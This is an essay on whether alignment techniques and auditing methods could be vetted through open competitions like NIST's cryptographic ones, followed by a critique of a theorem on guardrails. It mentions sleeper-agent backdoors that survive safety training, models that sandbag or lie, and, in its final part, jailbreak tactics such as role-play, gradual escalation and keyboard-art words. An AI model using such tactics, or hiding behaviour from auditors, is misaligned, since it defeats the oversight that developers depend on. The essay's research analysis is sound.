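# Could alignment techniques be vetted through an open competition like those NIST runs for cryptography?

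## How NIST selects cryptographic algorithms in the open

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, publishes standards for cryptographic algorithms, including the ciphers, hash functions and signature schemes that let computers keep data secret and detect forgeries. Since 1997 NIST has chosen several of the most important algorithms through open competitions. It publishes its requirements, accepts designs from anyone in the world, posts them, and invites outsiders to try to break them over several years before it chooses among the designs that remain unbroken. The first competition produced the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a cipher that now protects Wi-Fi networks, web traffic and encrypted disks.

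AI researchers have a somewhat similar problem. They have proposed many methods for getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend, and for checking whether a given system does, but it is hard to tell which methods would withstand a serious attempt to defeat them. Whether an open competition could help depends a good deal on how NIST runs its competitions.

### Why NIST opened the process

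A cipher scrambles a message under a secret key, and an attacker can in principle undo it by trying every key. NIST's standard cipher before the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) was the 1977 Data Encryption Standard (DES). It had a 56-bit key, which allows 2⁵⁶ possibilities, and by the late 1990s that was too few to prevent this attack. In *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard*, Smid (2021) recounts that thousands of computers working together recovered a DES key in 96 days in 1997, and that a purpose-built machine did it in 56 hours in 1998. Smid ran the AES effort at NIST and is proud of it, but he is frank about the agency's fears.

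The US government already had a newer cipher, SKIPJACK, with an 80-bit key. Its design was classified, and it came in a chip that let the authorities recover keys under a court order. To reassure the public, the government showed the cipher to five outside experts, who reported no significant risk of a shortcut attack, but few people changed their minds. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in the chip's key-recovery protocol. The cipher itself seems to have been sound, and it looked strong for its key length when the government published it in 1998. Vendors also had a commercial reason to avoid it, since they doubted that foreign customers would buy products with American key recovery. But outsiders could not check a classified design for themselves, and the report of five experts did not make up for that.

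NIST also had few cryptographers and no money to pay for outside research. It generally relied on the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, to judge how strong an algorithm was. So it offered honour to the winner and publishable problems to those who tried to break the algorithms. Smid writes that it was not at all clear this would be enough.

### AES from draft to standard

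Before asking for designs, NIST published draft requirements and evaluation criteria for comment on 2 January 1997. In April, 73 people debated them at a workshop. Their most useful decision was probably about key length. Critics had complained about the 56-bit DES key for twenty years, and now the participants, rather than the government, said that 128- and 256-bit keys should be mandatory. They also suggested letting designers make minor adjustments to their entries later, but not major redesigns.

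NIST then issued its call for proposals on 12 September 1997, setting out what it wanted, how secure the cipher had to be, what a submission had to contain and how NIST would choose. It wanted a block cipher, which scrambles data in blocks of a fixed size, here 128 bits, with keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits. The winner had to be royalty-free worldwide. NIST had already said at the workshop that the new cipher should be at least as secure as Triple DES (three passes of the old cipher) and significantly more efficient, because if no entry managed this, Triple DES might as well be the standard. *Status Report on the First Round* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 1999) lists security as the first criterion, followed by cost, which covered licensing, speed and memory, and then characteristics such as simplicity and flexibility.

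Designers had nine months to submit a cipher. Each submission had to include a complete written specification, working code in C and Java, and the designers' own analysis of how well the cipher resisted known attacks. NIST received 21 submissions and accepted the 15 that were complete, which came from entrants ranging from IBM and Deutsche Telekom to teams of two.

The public attack phase, in which outsiders try to break the published submissions and publish what they find, opened on 20 August 1998 at a conference in Ventura, California. NIST chose the place and date because cryptographers would already be travelling to the CRYPTO conference in nearby Santa Barbara. Few academics had come to NIST's own campus the year before. The designers presented their ciphers, and people in the audience proposed attacks on the spot. By the time comments closed in April 1999, NIST had received 28 papers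 and 56 sets of public comments.

In this setting, a cipher is broken when someone demonstrates an attack that does better than the submission's stated claim allows, even if the attack is impractical. MAGENTA, Deutsche Telekom's entry, was broken in this sense. Trying every 128-bit key would take 2¹²⁸ attempts. Cryptanalysts described an attack that needed 2³³ messages in both original and encrypted form, plus 2⁹⁷ steps of analysis. No computer can perform 2⁹⁷ steps, but that is about two billion times less work than trying all the keys, and it was enough to rule the cipher out. Nechvatal and colleagues list major attacks on five of the fifteen entries. NIST verified the attacks on MAGENTA and LOKI97, and it confirmed by statistical testing that a third cipher, HPC, had large families of keys that all encrypted data identically. The five ciphers were also among the slowest, which made the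 decision to drop them easier.

A team of NIST employees then met over two months to cut the list. They agreed that a thorough quantitative comparison was impossible, because some ciphers had reported breaks while others had received no comments on their security. They first narrowed the list on security, then considered the remaining criteria. The closest they had to a quantitative measure of security was the security margin. Block ciphers repeat a scrambling operation in rounds, and attackers generally succeed first against versions with some of the rounds removed. If the best estimate is that a cipher needs ten rounds to be secure and the designers specified twelve, its margin is 20 per cent. People disputed how to make that estimate, and NIST treated the figures with some caution.

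The five finalists were MARS, RC6, Rijndael, Serpent and Twofish. They were also the top five in a straw poll at the second conference, in Rome. In that poll, 77 people wanted Rijndael among the finalists and one did not, while LOKI97 had one supporter and 86 opponents. NIST regarded the poll as unofficial.

The second round ended in May 2000 without showing that any finalist was more secure than the others. At the third conference, in New York, the designers tended to think all five were probably strong enough. On a panel there, each was asked to name the best cipher other than his own. Four said Rijndael, provided it had 18 or more rounds. Vincent Rijmen, one of Rijndael's two Belgian designers, named RC6 and saw no need for the extra rounds. NIST did not add them.

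On 2 October 2000 NIST selected Rijndael, in large part because it performed consistently well on everything from smart cards to custom hardware. Bernstein (2024), a cryptographer who has entered and organised such contests, points out in the sceptical survey *Cryptographic competitions* that NIST rated Serpent's security margin "high" and Rijndael's "adequate", and that its only complaints about Serpent concerned performance. So the attack phase removed weak candidates, and NIST then chose among the unbroken ciphers largely on speed.

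Even that judgement rested on shaky measurements. Eli Biham, a co-designer of Serpent, reported that Rijndael took 1,276 processor cycles to encrypt a block on a Pentium chip. The Twofish team reported 320 cycles for Rijndael on the same kind of chip. Bernstein thinks the most likely explanation is that one program was better written than the other. NIST's later post-quantum and lightweight processes required entrants to supply software written to a common interface, so anyone could test all the entries with the same public kit.

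After selecting Rijndael, NIST published a draft standard in February 2001, took another round of comments, and announced the approved standard on 6 December 2001, nearly five years after its first notice.

### What goes into a submission

NIST's requirements for the post-quantum process, two decades after AES, are more explicit about what a submission must contain. *Algorithm Specifications and Supporting Documentation* lists the required items, most of which are there to help people trying to break the algorithm.

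The specification must explain the important design decisions and be complete enough for a stranger to implement the algorithm from it. Designers also submit known-answer tests, which pair sample inputs with the outputs a correct implementation must produce. If the algorithm uses random numbers, the designers fix their values so that the output is always the same. Someone who writes the algorithm from scratch can then check their implementation before they start to attack the algorithm.

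The designers also state how strong they expect each version of the algorithm to be, using categories that NIST defines, and give their reasons. They summarise the known attacks, estimate how much work each would take, and list the algorithm's limitations along with its advantages. They explain where any constants in the design came from, to help rule out a back door. NIST even encouraged designers to specify weaker versions of their own algorithms, and to show how the choice of settings affects whether known attacks become feasible. An attacker who breaks a weaker version can use what he learns to estimate how hard the full version would be to break.

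NIST's *Requirements for the Submission Packages* (2017) excluded classified and proprietary designs and barred designers from amending a package after the deadline except at times NIST specified, which fell between rounds. NIST allowed small changes for security or efficiency, with a written justification, but not substantial redesigns. It might also ask teams with similar algorithms to merge. NIST grew less tolerant of changes as the field narrowed, and in 2020, with seven finalists left, it warned that larger changes might be a sign that an algorithm was not mature enough to standardise.

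### How long the processes took

The processes after AES had more entries and more rounds. The SHA-3 process sought a hash function, which reduces a file of any length to a short fingerprint. The post-quantum process sought replacements for algorithms that a large quantum computer would break, and the lightweight process sought ciphers and hash functions for devices with very little computing power. Bernstein gives the number of candidates in each round and counts months from the submission deadline. The last column adds the months between NIST's first announcement and that deadline.

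| Process | Announcement to deadline | Candidates remaining (months after the deadline) | Announcement to first selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES | 17 months | 15 (0), 5 (14), 1 (28) | 45 months |
| SHA-3 | 21 months | 51 (0), 14 (9), 5 (26), 1 (48) | 69 months |
| Post-quantum | 20 months | 69 (0), 26 (13), 15 (31), 4 selected and 4 kept under study (55) | 75 months |
| Lightweight | 30 months | 56 (0), 32 (6), 10 (25), 1 (48) | 78 months |

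These are counts of accepted entries, and NIST received more. It received 82 for the post-quantum process, according to Industrial Cyber's *NIST seeks comments on three draft FIPS documents covering post-quantum cryptography*. For SHA-3 it received 64, from 200 cryptographers, according to Bernstein's website of the same name as his survey. In each case, one and a half to two and a half years passed before there were any entries to attack, because NIST was settling the criteria and entrants were designing their algorithms. For the post-quantum process, for instance, NIST took public comments on a draft of its call until September 2016, and the deadline for entries was November 2017.

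NIST chose Keccak as the SHA-3 winner in October 2012 but did not publish the standard until August 2015.

NIST continued the post-quantum process after its first selection. Its *Third Round Status Report* announced that four more key-establishment candidates, BIKE, Classic McEliece, HQC and SIKE, would advance to a fourth round, and that NIST would issue a new call for signature schemes. Researchers then broke SIKE. By 2026, nine candidates from the new call had reached its third round, according to Quantum Computing Report's *NIST Advances Nine Post-Quantum Digital Signature Candidates to Third Evaluation Round*.

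### Why NIST avoided the word "competition"

NIST wrote in its *Call for Proposals* for post-quantum algorithms that the process "should not be treated as a competition". The AES entrants had all been block ciphers, which NIST could rank by security margin and speed. The post-quantum entrants were building replacements for public-key encryption and digital signatures, which have more complicated requirements than a block cipher or a hash function. Nobody knew precisely what a quantum computer would be able to do, so the attacker's powers were also uncertain. The candidates rested on different mathematics, including lattices, error-correcting codes and hash functions. NIST thought that comparing them directly might be difficult or impossible, and that it might never have good grounds for calling one "better" than another.

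NIST therefore set out to select several acceptable algorithms rather than a single winner. The AES participants had debated the same choice in New York. Several winners would have given users a backup if one cipher was broken, but vendors said they would have to implement all of them for their products to work together, and most participants preferred a single winner.

Even so, the post-quantum process used the same basic procedure as the AES competition. Anyone could submit an algorithm or attack the submissions. A panel of NIST employees made the decisions, weighing public comments alongside its own analysis, and under NIST's *Evaluation Criteria* (2017) it was to publish all the results of that analysis. The term "open competition" fits well enough, but the agency's reservations still matter here because proposals for making AI systems safe differ from one another at least as much as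 lattices differ from hash functions. The post-quantum process is therefore probably a closer model for them than AES.

### What makes the process work

The security goal is short. For a block cipher, it is roughly that nobody without the key should be able to do better than trying keys. Cryptographers use longer and more exact definitions, but the designer, the attacker and the organiser all share the same one, and each can tell whether a given attack counts as a break. Bernstein suggests that organisers limit the complexity of the goals so that attackers can concentrate, though he concedes that simple goals may represent users' needs badly. A mistake in the goals affects every entrant. Bernstein's example is SHA-3, where entrants had to ensure that finding an input to match a given fingerprint would take an astronomical 2⁵¹² steps. He calls that level useless and thinks it made the resulting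 standard considerably larger and slower than it needed to be.

These competitions also give the organiser a fixed target, meaning that the task, the system and the criterion of success stay the same for every submitter and attacker throughout the process. This is easy with ciphers. Nechvatal and colleagues remark that RC6 was simple enough to memorise. Cryptanalysts in different countries can work on exactly the same RC6, and what they learn in the first month is still true in the twentieth unless its designers revise it. They know everything about the cipher except the key, so any of them can be an adaptive attacker, someone who knows the defence and designs the attack against it.

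Finally, sceptics can check an attack for themselves, sometimes by running it as a program. An attack that needs 2⁹⁷ steps is too long to run, but they can follow the mathematics or run it on a cut-down version of the algorithm. During the AES competition, NIST worried that NSA might report a classified weakness in a candidate, which outsiders could not check, and that NIST would have to drop the candidate without being able to say why. Smid reports that the two agencies discussed the problem and found no good solution, but luckily it never came up.

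### Techniques, audits and models

An AI competition could accept either alignment techniques or auditing methods, though both are less neatly defined than cryptographic algorithms. An alignment technique is a way of training or modifying a model so that it pursues what its developers intend, such as training a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers. An auditing method is a procedure for finding out whether a model has undesired objectives or hidden behaviour, perhaps by questioning it, searching its training data or examining its internal computations.

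Testing an auditing method requires a model with a known flaw, and nobody knows for certain what flaws an ordinary model has. Researchers therefore use model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a particular flaw. In an auditing game, a red team prepares such models and a blue team tries to find the flaw without being told what it is. The red team can then check the blue team's answers. This resembles the known-answer tests in a NIST submission package, although those only check whether a cipher has been implemented correctly, not whether it is secure.

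Vetting a technique also differs from evaluating a model. When testers put a model through a set of tasks or attacks, they learn about that model. They can't attack a technique directly, only a model that someone has applied it to using particular data. Even if that model holds up, developers will mostly want to use the technique on other models, usually later and more capable ones, and the result may not transfer to them. Cryptographers hardly face this problem, because the Rijndael that they attacked in 1999 is, round for round, the cipher that people run today. An organiser could get a target nearly as stable by running the contest on an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes its parameters so that anyone can run an unchanging copy. However, a technique that survived would have been vetted only on that model.

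## The case for an open competition in alignment

No standards body appears to have published a plan for a NIST-style competition in alignment, and no researcher seems to have written out a full proposal, with a call for alignment techniques or auditing methods, years of public attack and a final selection. Several people have proposed parts of it. The case for a full competition therefore relies on their arguments for those parts, or on cryptographers' arguments about cryptography.

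### Who has proposed what

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger came closest in *Automating Auditing*, a research proposal he wrote for Redwood Research, then a new alignment organisation. He built on an auditing game that a team at OpenAI used to measure its progress in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. In the game, an auditor looks for a flaw planted in a model. For example, an image classifier might label any picture containing both dogs and cats as a rifle.

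Hubinger's version uses language models and has three players. A judge specifies how the model should behave. An attacker produces a model that violates the specification as badly as he thinks he can without being caught. An auditor can examine the model's internals and run it on any input, but sees neither its training data nor the original model, and must describe what is wrong with the attacker's model. The judge then scores the description. In one of Hubinger's examples, the attacker trains a model on false capital cities, the auditor finds the errors among the facts stored in the model, and the judge gives a high score. In another, the attacker tries to remove all information about transformers, the design behind today's language models, but removes less than he intended. The auditor reports what is actually missing, and the judge rewards the report even though it differs from the attacker's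 account.

Hubinger wrote that he would be excited to see anybody try the game, but he did not propose a public call for entries, a deadline or a selection. The second half of his plan, training a model to do the auditor's job, brings the game closer to a competition. A human auditor's skill is hard to submit, whereas an automated auditor is software that strangers could run, attack and compare with other automated auditors.

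The other proposals are less like a NIST competition. *Security Mindset* is a post about software security on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write. Its commenters discussed a tournament in which builders would propose alignment schemes and breakers would attack them. The post recommends bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws, and others have suggested similar "safety bounties" for dangerous behaviour in AI systems. A bounty programme has attackers but no competing entries from which to select a winner.

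Miyazono's *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*, written for the US think tank IFP, proposes a $250 million federal pilot. Sleeper agents are models that behave normally until a trigger, such as a particular phrase, sets off hidden behaviour. Red teams would test how easily someone could tamper with a company's models, blue teams would work on prevention, and some of the money would be awarded through prize challenges. But officials would choose the teams, and the new office could classify its tools and data, which is roughly what NIST set out to avoid with AES. IAPS's *AI Integrity* recommends government-led exercises in which private security companies try to poison the training of leading models. The US military's research agency will fund work on interpretability, control and robustness through its AI Forge programme, but as ordinary research (DARPA, 2026). NIST itself has collaborated on a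 contest to detect tampering with AI data (NIST, *Spotlight*). All of these imply an interest in large-scale adversarial testing, but none calls for an open competition like NIST's for cryptography.

### Why designers need outsiders

The argument for a competition starts from a remark by Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer who helped design Twofish. In *Schneier's Law*, he writes that anyone "can create an algorithm that he himself can't break". The hard part is creating one that nobody else can break after years of analysis, and the only way he knows to establish that is to have the best cryptographers spend those years analyzing it. Schneier doesn't claim to have been the first to make this point. Charles Babbage remarked in 1864 that everyone who knows even a little about deciphering is convinced he can construct a cipher that nobody else could read. Schneier thinks his own contribution was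 to extend the point from ciphers to security systems in general. His warning is about designers who try to break their own schemes, fail, and count the failure as evidence that the schemes are strong.

Machine-learning researchers make the same error. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini describes a defence for image classifiers. Attackers usually compute which tiny changes to an image would most increase a classifier's error, and make those changes. These changes made the defended classifier more accurate, and the defence's designers had an argument for why they should. Carlini made the opposite changes, which took an edit of one character in the code. His attack cut the classifier's accuracy from about 92 per cent on ordinary images to 5 per cent. The paper on the defence had appeared at a top computer security conference, so its reviewers had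 missed the flaw too. Carlini adds that researchers know more about testing image classifiers than about testing anything else in his field.

The company that trains an AI model usually also chooses the tests for its alignment methods, runs them and decides what to publish. In one of the larger exceptions, in August 2025, OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes to members of the public who could find new vulnerabilities in two of its open-weight models (Weedon, 2025, *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*). But participants attacked finished models, so a successful attack would not show which of OpenAI's methods was at fault, or whether another company's method would have done better.

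### A common target and rival entrants

To compare methods, researchers need to test them on the same models. If one team reports that its auditing tool found hidden behaviour in its own test model, and a second team reports a success on a different model, nobody can say which tool is better. *AuditBench* (2026) partly fixes this by building a set of model organisms that differ in what they hide and in how they were trained to hide it, then running several auditing tools on the whole set. A competition would do this for methods from anyone who entered, and it would add people with a motive to make the methods fail.

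An entrant who breaks a rival's design improves his own chances and usually gets a paper out of it. "Cryptography is best when it's chosen by competition," Schneier wrote in *America's Next Top Hash Function Begins* (2008), nineteen days after the deadline for SHA-3 entries. He was one of the entrants, having designed a hash function called Skein with seven others. By then designers had made 28 of the 64 submissions public, and people had already broken six of those, before NIST had finished checking which submissions were complete. Schneier expected the competing groups to spend the next few years attacking one another's work.

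Alignment researchers have less reason to attack each other's ideas. One participant in the LessWrong discussion attributed this to status. He argued that whoever solves alignment will be famous, which gives people a motive to overlook weak points in their own schemes. Those who break schemes mostly annoy people and get little credit, because everyone assumes that most schemes are easy to break. He had offered $1,000 to anyone who changed his view, and nobody had taken it up. This is weak evidence, since the person he was talking to had never heard of the offer. He liked the idea of a public leaderboard showing how many days each proposal had gone unbroken.

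Prize money alone probably wouldn't be enough to attract skilled analysts. In *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests*, Schneier (1998) estimated that at $125 an hour, a $10,000 prize covers two weeks' work by a competent cryptanalyst, who might find nothing or be beaten to the result. People who are good at this work would rather analyse something they can publish on. Schneier exempted AES from his criticism, and his own team was offering $10,000 for the best criticism of Twofish, whatever form it took. He thought that offer was fair because the cipher was public and completely specified, and the team had set no arbitrary definition of winning.

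An open competition would also give researchers practice in designing and breaking alignment techniques, even if the winner were unremarkable. In *A New Secure Hash Standard*, Schneier recalls that the AES competition prompted a great deal of research into designing and breaking block ciphers, and that he learned an enormous amount from it. Alignment is a younger field with fewer experienced attackers, so it might gain more from the practice than cryptography did.

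### What a public record adds

Suppose a developer announces that its testers spent three months attacking a new alignment technique and found no flaws. Outsiders don't know how good the testers were, what they tried, or whether the developer would have disclosed a successful attack. In 1998, Schneier considered the amount of analysis the true measure of trustworthiness, and outsiders can't judge how much analysis a private test involved.

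In a public attack phase, cryptanalysts publish their attacks, including those on reduced-round versions of a design, so a sceptic can see how far they got and which approaches they tried. The record is incomplete, since few people write papers about ideas that failed, but anyone can add to it, and it stays useful for a long time. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), a test of whether language models can do cryptanalysis, draws on 128 designs from the AES, SHA-3 and post-quantum processes. Nearly all of them lost, and the oldest had been public for more than twenty-five years. An alignment competition would leave a similar record of methods and the attacks that worked on them, which later researchers could use to test new ideas.

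### Three kinds of entry

Advocates have to say what people would enter, and the candidates differ a lot in how well they suit the format.

Safeguards against misuse, such as the filters and training that stop a model from helping a user write malware, are the easiest to attack in public. The attacker shows a break by producing the forbidden output. Companies and governments already run such contests, and CAISI, NIST's own AI centre, calls them "a unique way to assess how secure today's AI systems are" in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Sahai, Goyal and colleagues describe the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, in which five university teams built safe coding assistants and five built automated attackers to compete against them in head-to-head tournaments. For the second year, Amazon's call for proposals offered up to ten teams $250,000 each, with another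 $700,000 in prizes. However, safeguards are only loosely related to alignment in the sense used here. A model could refuse every malicious request and still pursue something its developers never intended when no attacker is present.

Most people would want to vet training techniques. An entrant would submit a recipe, the organiser would apply it to a model, and attackers would look for undesired objectives in the result. If they found none, nobody could check whether they had missed any. The organiser could instead start from a model organism and ask entrants to train away its known flaw. Miyazono motivates his pilot with a 2024 experiment of this sort, in which researchers deliberately trained sleeper agents, then applied standard safety training and found that the hidden behaviour survived. A competition could produce more useful results like this, but only for techniques that remove an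 existing flaw. To vet techniques that prevent flaws from arising, the organiser would need an auditing method that could reliably tell whether a model has any.

In a competition for auditing methods, the organiser knows the right answer because the red team planted the flaw. A break is also fairly easy to define as a model with a planted flaw that the method misses, even though its designers claimed it would catch flaws of that type. One method can also be run on many models, so it doesn't depend on any one of them.

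Researchers have also worked out some of the rules. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which concerns models that deliberately do badly on tests, withheld the red team's strategies and training data from the blue team. It also barred the blue team from comparing the suspect models with one another or working out which original models they came from, because an outside evaluator with a single untrusted model could do neither.

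The closest real example is Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), a lie-detection contest from the summer of 2026. Entrants wrote programs to judge whether a language model was lying, which the rules define as stating something the model believes to be false. The organisers infer a model's beliefs from what it says consistently when nothing pushes it to lie. Nine independent teams prepared the test data. The call for these teams, Cadenza Labs' *Red Team*, offered each up to $25,000 plus computing costs to devise lies that current detectors would miss. Entrants could practise on 72,863 labelled statements from four open-weight models. The organisers then ranked detectors on unseen data by how reliably they rated lies as more suspicious than honest statements. All submissions became open source.

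Like NIST's competitions, this set-up has a common target, opponents and published methods, but it lacks their long attack phase. Entrants had four weeks, and the red teams were due to deliver their data before the detectors existed, so the red teams could not design lies to fool a particular detector. An advocate would keep the set-up, publish the detectors, and then give everyone a year or two to build models that fool them.

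### Whether the maxim reaches beyond ciphers

All of this assumes that a lesson from cryptography carries over to alignment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on the alignment problem, thinks much of it does. Security engineers face intelligent adversaries who will look for any flaw, and he writes in *AI safety mindset* that AI safety researchers deal with systems that may become smarter than people and find unforeseen ways to reach their objectives. *Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset* quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who goes further, as saying that "if something is an alignment problem then it's a security problem". One of his reasons is that an adversary will probably engineer any serious failure before it arises by itself. If he is right, finding flaws planted by a red team is reasonable practice for finding those that arise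 naturally.

Not everyone accepted the comparison. Arbital's *Show me what you've broken*, a page from an online reference work on alignment, draws on Schneier's maxim to advise people who want to show competence in computer security, cryptography or alignment theory to begin by exposing flaws in existing solutions. A commenter objected, in an exchange that also appears on LessWrong, that this is not true of modern cryptography, except perhaps for cipher design, where "we couldn't break it" is generally the best result anyone can hope for. He thought people could say much more in the rest of cryptography and in value alignment. The other participant replied that security and cryptography both begin with understanding how to break systems, and that breaking a widely used one is a recognised way to earn prestige.

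They were partly addressing different questions, one about how people prove their competence and the other about what evidence can support a design. A competition depends more on the evidence. The objector is right that cryptographers can often prove that anyone who breaks a scheme could also solve some well-studied mathematical problem. Such a proof still leaves a need for attackers, since people believe the problem is hard mainly because nobody has solved it. NIST still invited attacks on the post-quantum candidates, which rested on problems like these.

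His claim about alignment looks weaker. Nobody can currently prove anything comparable about the objectives of a large language model. The evidence that a technique works is that the resulting model passed a set of tests, which is close to "we couldn't break it". His own reason for applying the maxim to ciphers ought therefore to apply to alignment today. If theorists one day prove useful things about a trained model's objectives, a competition will have less to offer.

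A related worry is that alignment researchers don't yet know how to judge entries. According to a comment that Financial Cryptography (2007) published, cryptographers had this argument about hash functions at the end of a NIST workshop before the SHA-3 competition. One camp wanted to go ahead in case attacks on the existing functions got worse. The other, which included some of the biggest names in the field, wanted to wait until they knew more about how to judge a competition. NIST went ahead and got a standard that nobody has broken, along with the excessive security requirement that Bernstein complains about. An advocate can cite this as evidence that organisers don't need to settle every question first, although the SHA-3 camps disagreed about much less than alignment researchers do.

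### When the breakers run out of ideas

In the LessWrong tournament discussion, a participant with experience of security exercises liked the plan but warned that the breakers might run out of ideas, and that everyone might then mistake this for a victory for the builders. This has happened in cryptography. Schneier recounts that in the mid-1980s the designers of a cipher called FEAL published an encrypted file and offered a prize to the first person to recover the message. Nobody won, but cryptographers repeatedly broke the cipher by other means, and everyone came to agree that it was badly flawed.

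The participants suggested giving breakers partial credit for describing roughly how a scheme might fail, without having to demonstrate it. The organiser could also give breakers far more time than the builders, to imitate the gap in intelligence between an advanced AI and the people overseeing it. Or the organiser could keep raising the bounty, on the theory that a large unclaimed prize is a strong sign that the scheme is sound.

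Generous rules for attackers would help somewhat. FEAL's prize went unclaimed partly because attackers had so little to work with under its rules, whereas in a NIST-style process they get everything except the key. But the AES attackers also knew several general methods for attacking block ciphers and could try each of them on every entry, while people attacking an auditing method would have to invent many of their attacks as they went. Two years without a successful attack would therefore be weaker evidence for an alignment technique than they were for Rijndael. They would probably still be stronger evidence than three months without one inside a single company, whose testers can run out of ideas just as easily.

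## The case for continuous testing instead

An open competition ends when the organiser chooses a winner. Some people who work on AI security think this makes it unsuitable for their problem, because attackers will keep inventing new attacks as long as a system is in use. They would rather developers test and repair their systems indefinitely, much as software companies keep issuing patches.

The fullest statement of this view comes from Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST who works on attacks against machine-learning systems. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) claims to prove that no finite set of guardrails can block every harmful prompt. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the final version in May 2026. In June, NIST announced the paper as support for moving from a "one and done" security model to continuous monitoring and updating.

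Neither Vassilev's paper nor the announcement discusses whether to choose safeguards or alignment techniques by competition. They could easily be mistaken for a decision against holding one for AI, because NIST also runs the cryptographic competitions and because Quality Digest reprinted the announcement under the title *NIST Supports Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems* (2026). NIST's catalogue lists the paper as a journal article, and NIST does not seem to have adopted it as agency policy in any document.

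### What the theorem states

Vassilev uses "alignment" in a narrow sense. A system is aligned if it processes acceptable prompts and blocks unacceptable ones, according to a policy its operator has chosen. It is secure if it keeps doing so under attack. Guardrails are whatever enforces the policy, from cleaning training data to filtering the model's answers. Vassilev represents them all as a "checker", a program that takes a statement and a proposed proof, and accepts only if the statement is true and the proof is valid.

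He starts with an ideal system that takes prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. The policy then forbids infinitely many prompts, because an attacker can lengthen any forbidden prompt by putting a harmless request about the weather in front of it and telling the system to ignore that request. The theorem is that for every checker, there is some true statement about a forbidden prompt for which the checker will accept no proof.

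The proof adapts a 1974 argument by Gregory Chaitin, which is a version of Kurt Gödel's result that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every mathematical truth. It uses the statement "every program that outputs the prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits", where *n* is a large number. The statement is false of a very repetitive prompt, because a short program can print it. But only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt. Since infinitely many prompts are forbidden, the statement must be true of infinitely many of them.

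Suppose a program goes through the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, shortest first, and prints the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of the statement. The only part of the program that grows with *n* is *n* itself, which takes about log₂ *n* bits, or 30 bits when *n* is a billion. So for a large enough *n*, the whole program is shorter than *n* bits. If it printed a prompt, it would be printing something that, according to an accepted proof, no program that short can print. The program therefore runs forever, so the checker never accepts a proof of the statement for any prompt, although the statement is true of infinitely many.

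Real systems have a finite context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Vassilev gives a second theorem for these systems, with nearly the same proof. He adds that the windows are so large that nobody has the resources to test every string that fits.

### Where the proof falls short

Vassilev's proof does not establish his conclusion that some prompts will evade any policy and jailbreak the system, meaning that they get it to do what its guardrails prohibit. The statement that the checker cannot prove is about the length of the programs that print *x*. A guardrail has to decide whether *x* is forbidden, which is a different and sometimes easy question. For example, a few lines of code can perfectly enforce a ban on prompts containing the word "bomb", whatever their length, even though the same code could never prove that no short program prints a given prompt.

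The prompts in the proof are also odd examples of successful attacks, since Vassilev takes them from the set that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks". The search program has to go through that set, which assumes there is some way to list its members.

The finite version has another problem, because the search program has to contain the checker. By Vassilev's conversion, a million-token window holds about four million characters, and a program only slightly longer than a prompt can always print it. If the checker is a one-gigabyte neural network, the search program is much longer than any such printing program, and the contradiction disappears. Choosing a programming language with the checker built in could avoid this, but Vassilev leaves the size of the program's fixed part out of his analysis.

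Nobody seems to have published a detailed criticism of the proof. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) reported the conclusion as NIST gave it. Hasan's *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) builds on Vassilev's paper and reaches a more modest result. For large *n*, no fixed verifier can prove of any behaviour both that it complies with the policy and that it has no description shorter than *n* bits. Hasan infers that some compliant behaviour will go uncertified, but this is slightly too strong, since a verifier might prove compliance and fail only to prove the claim about description length. In any case, a system that cannot certify good behaviour errs by blocking too much, whereas a jailbreak gets prohibited behaviour past the system.

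*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, November 2026) proves a more careful theorem. It assumes that a model can produce any string of text, and shows that a perfect guard, one that blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one, exists if and only if some algorithm can decide whether an output violates the policy. Such an algorithm exists for a list of banned phrases, but not for policies that judge a text by whether it is true, or a program by what it does when run. Under those policies, every guard will be wrong about infinitely many outputs. The operator can still choose which kind of mistake the guard makes. For example, a guard can block everything forbidden if it also blocks infinitely many permitted outputs.

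*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) contains a similar result for guardrails that decide which programs an AI agent may run. It also contains a simpler result, that a finite blacklist cannot cover an infinite set of dangerous programs, which is probably closest to what people have in mind when they hear about Vassilev's theorem. This is true of a blacklist that names programs one by one, but a one-line rule can cover infinitely many programs.

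So no perfect guard is possible for some policies. Amer and colleagues point out that this puts no lower limit on the average error, because infinitely many mistakes can still be very rare in use. Instead of requiring that a system never produce a certain output, they suggest setting a tolerated error rate under a stated pattern of use and against a stated adversary. An organiser could put such a requirement in a call for proposals.

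### The argument from language

Vassilev also makes an informal case, which is more persuasive than the theorem. Guardrails have to interpret prompts, and attackers exploit ambiguity. One of his examples is "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks", which might come from a historian, a cryptography student or a thief. Attackers write their requests as poetry or wrap them in role-play. They escalate gradually over a conversation, quoting the model's earlier replies back to it. They draw a forbidden word with keyboard symbols and tell the model how to read it. Some are extremely polite. Cipher designers don't have this problem, because a cipher scrambles every message in the same way whatever it means.

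Operators may also change their minds about what to forbid. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser told Quanta Magazine that she did not know what it means to align a model with human values, since those values "seem to be a moving target".

In NIST's announcement, Vassilev recommends that red teams constantly search for new adversarial prompts to find them before real attackers do, that developers keep updating guardrails to block the prompts they find, and that organisations plan for successful attacks by limiting the damage and recovering quickly. The preprint of his paper includes only the first two recommendations, as a single loop of searching and updating. It says cautiously that prompts that defeated the old guardrails "may not work" against the new ones.

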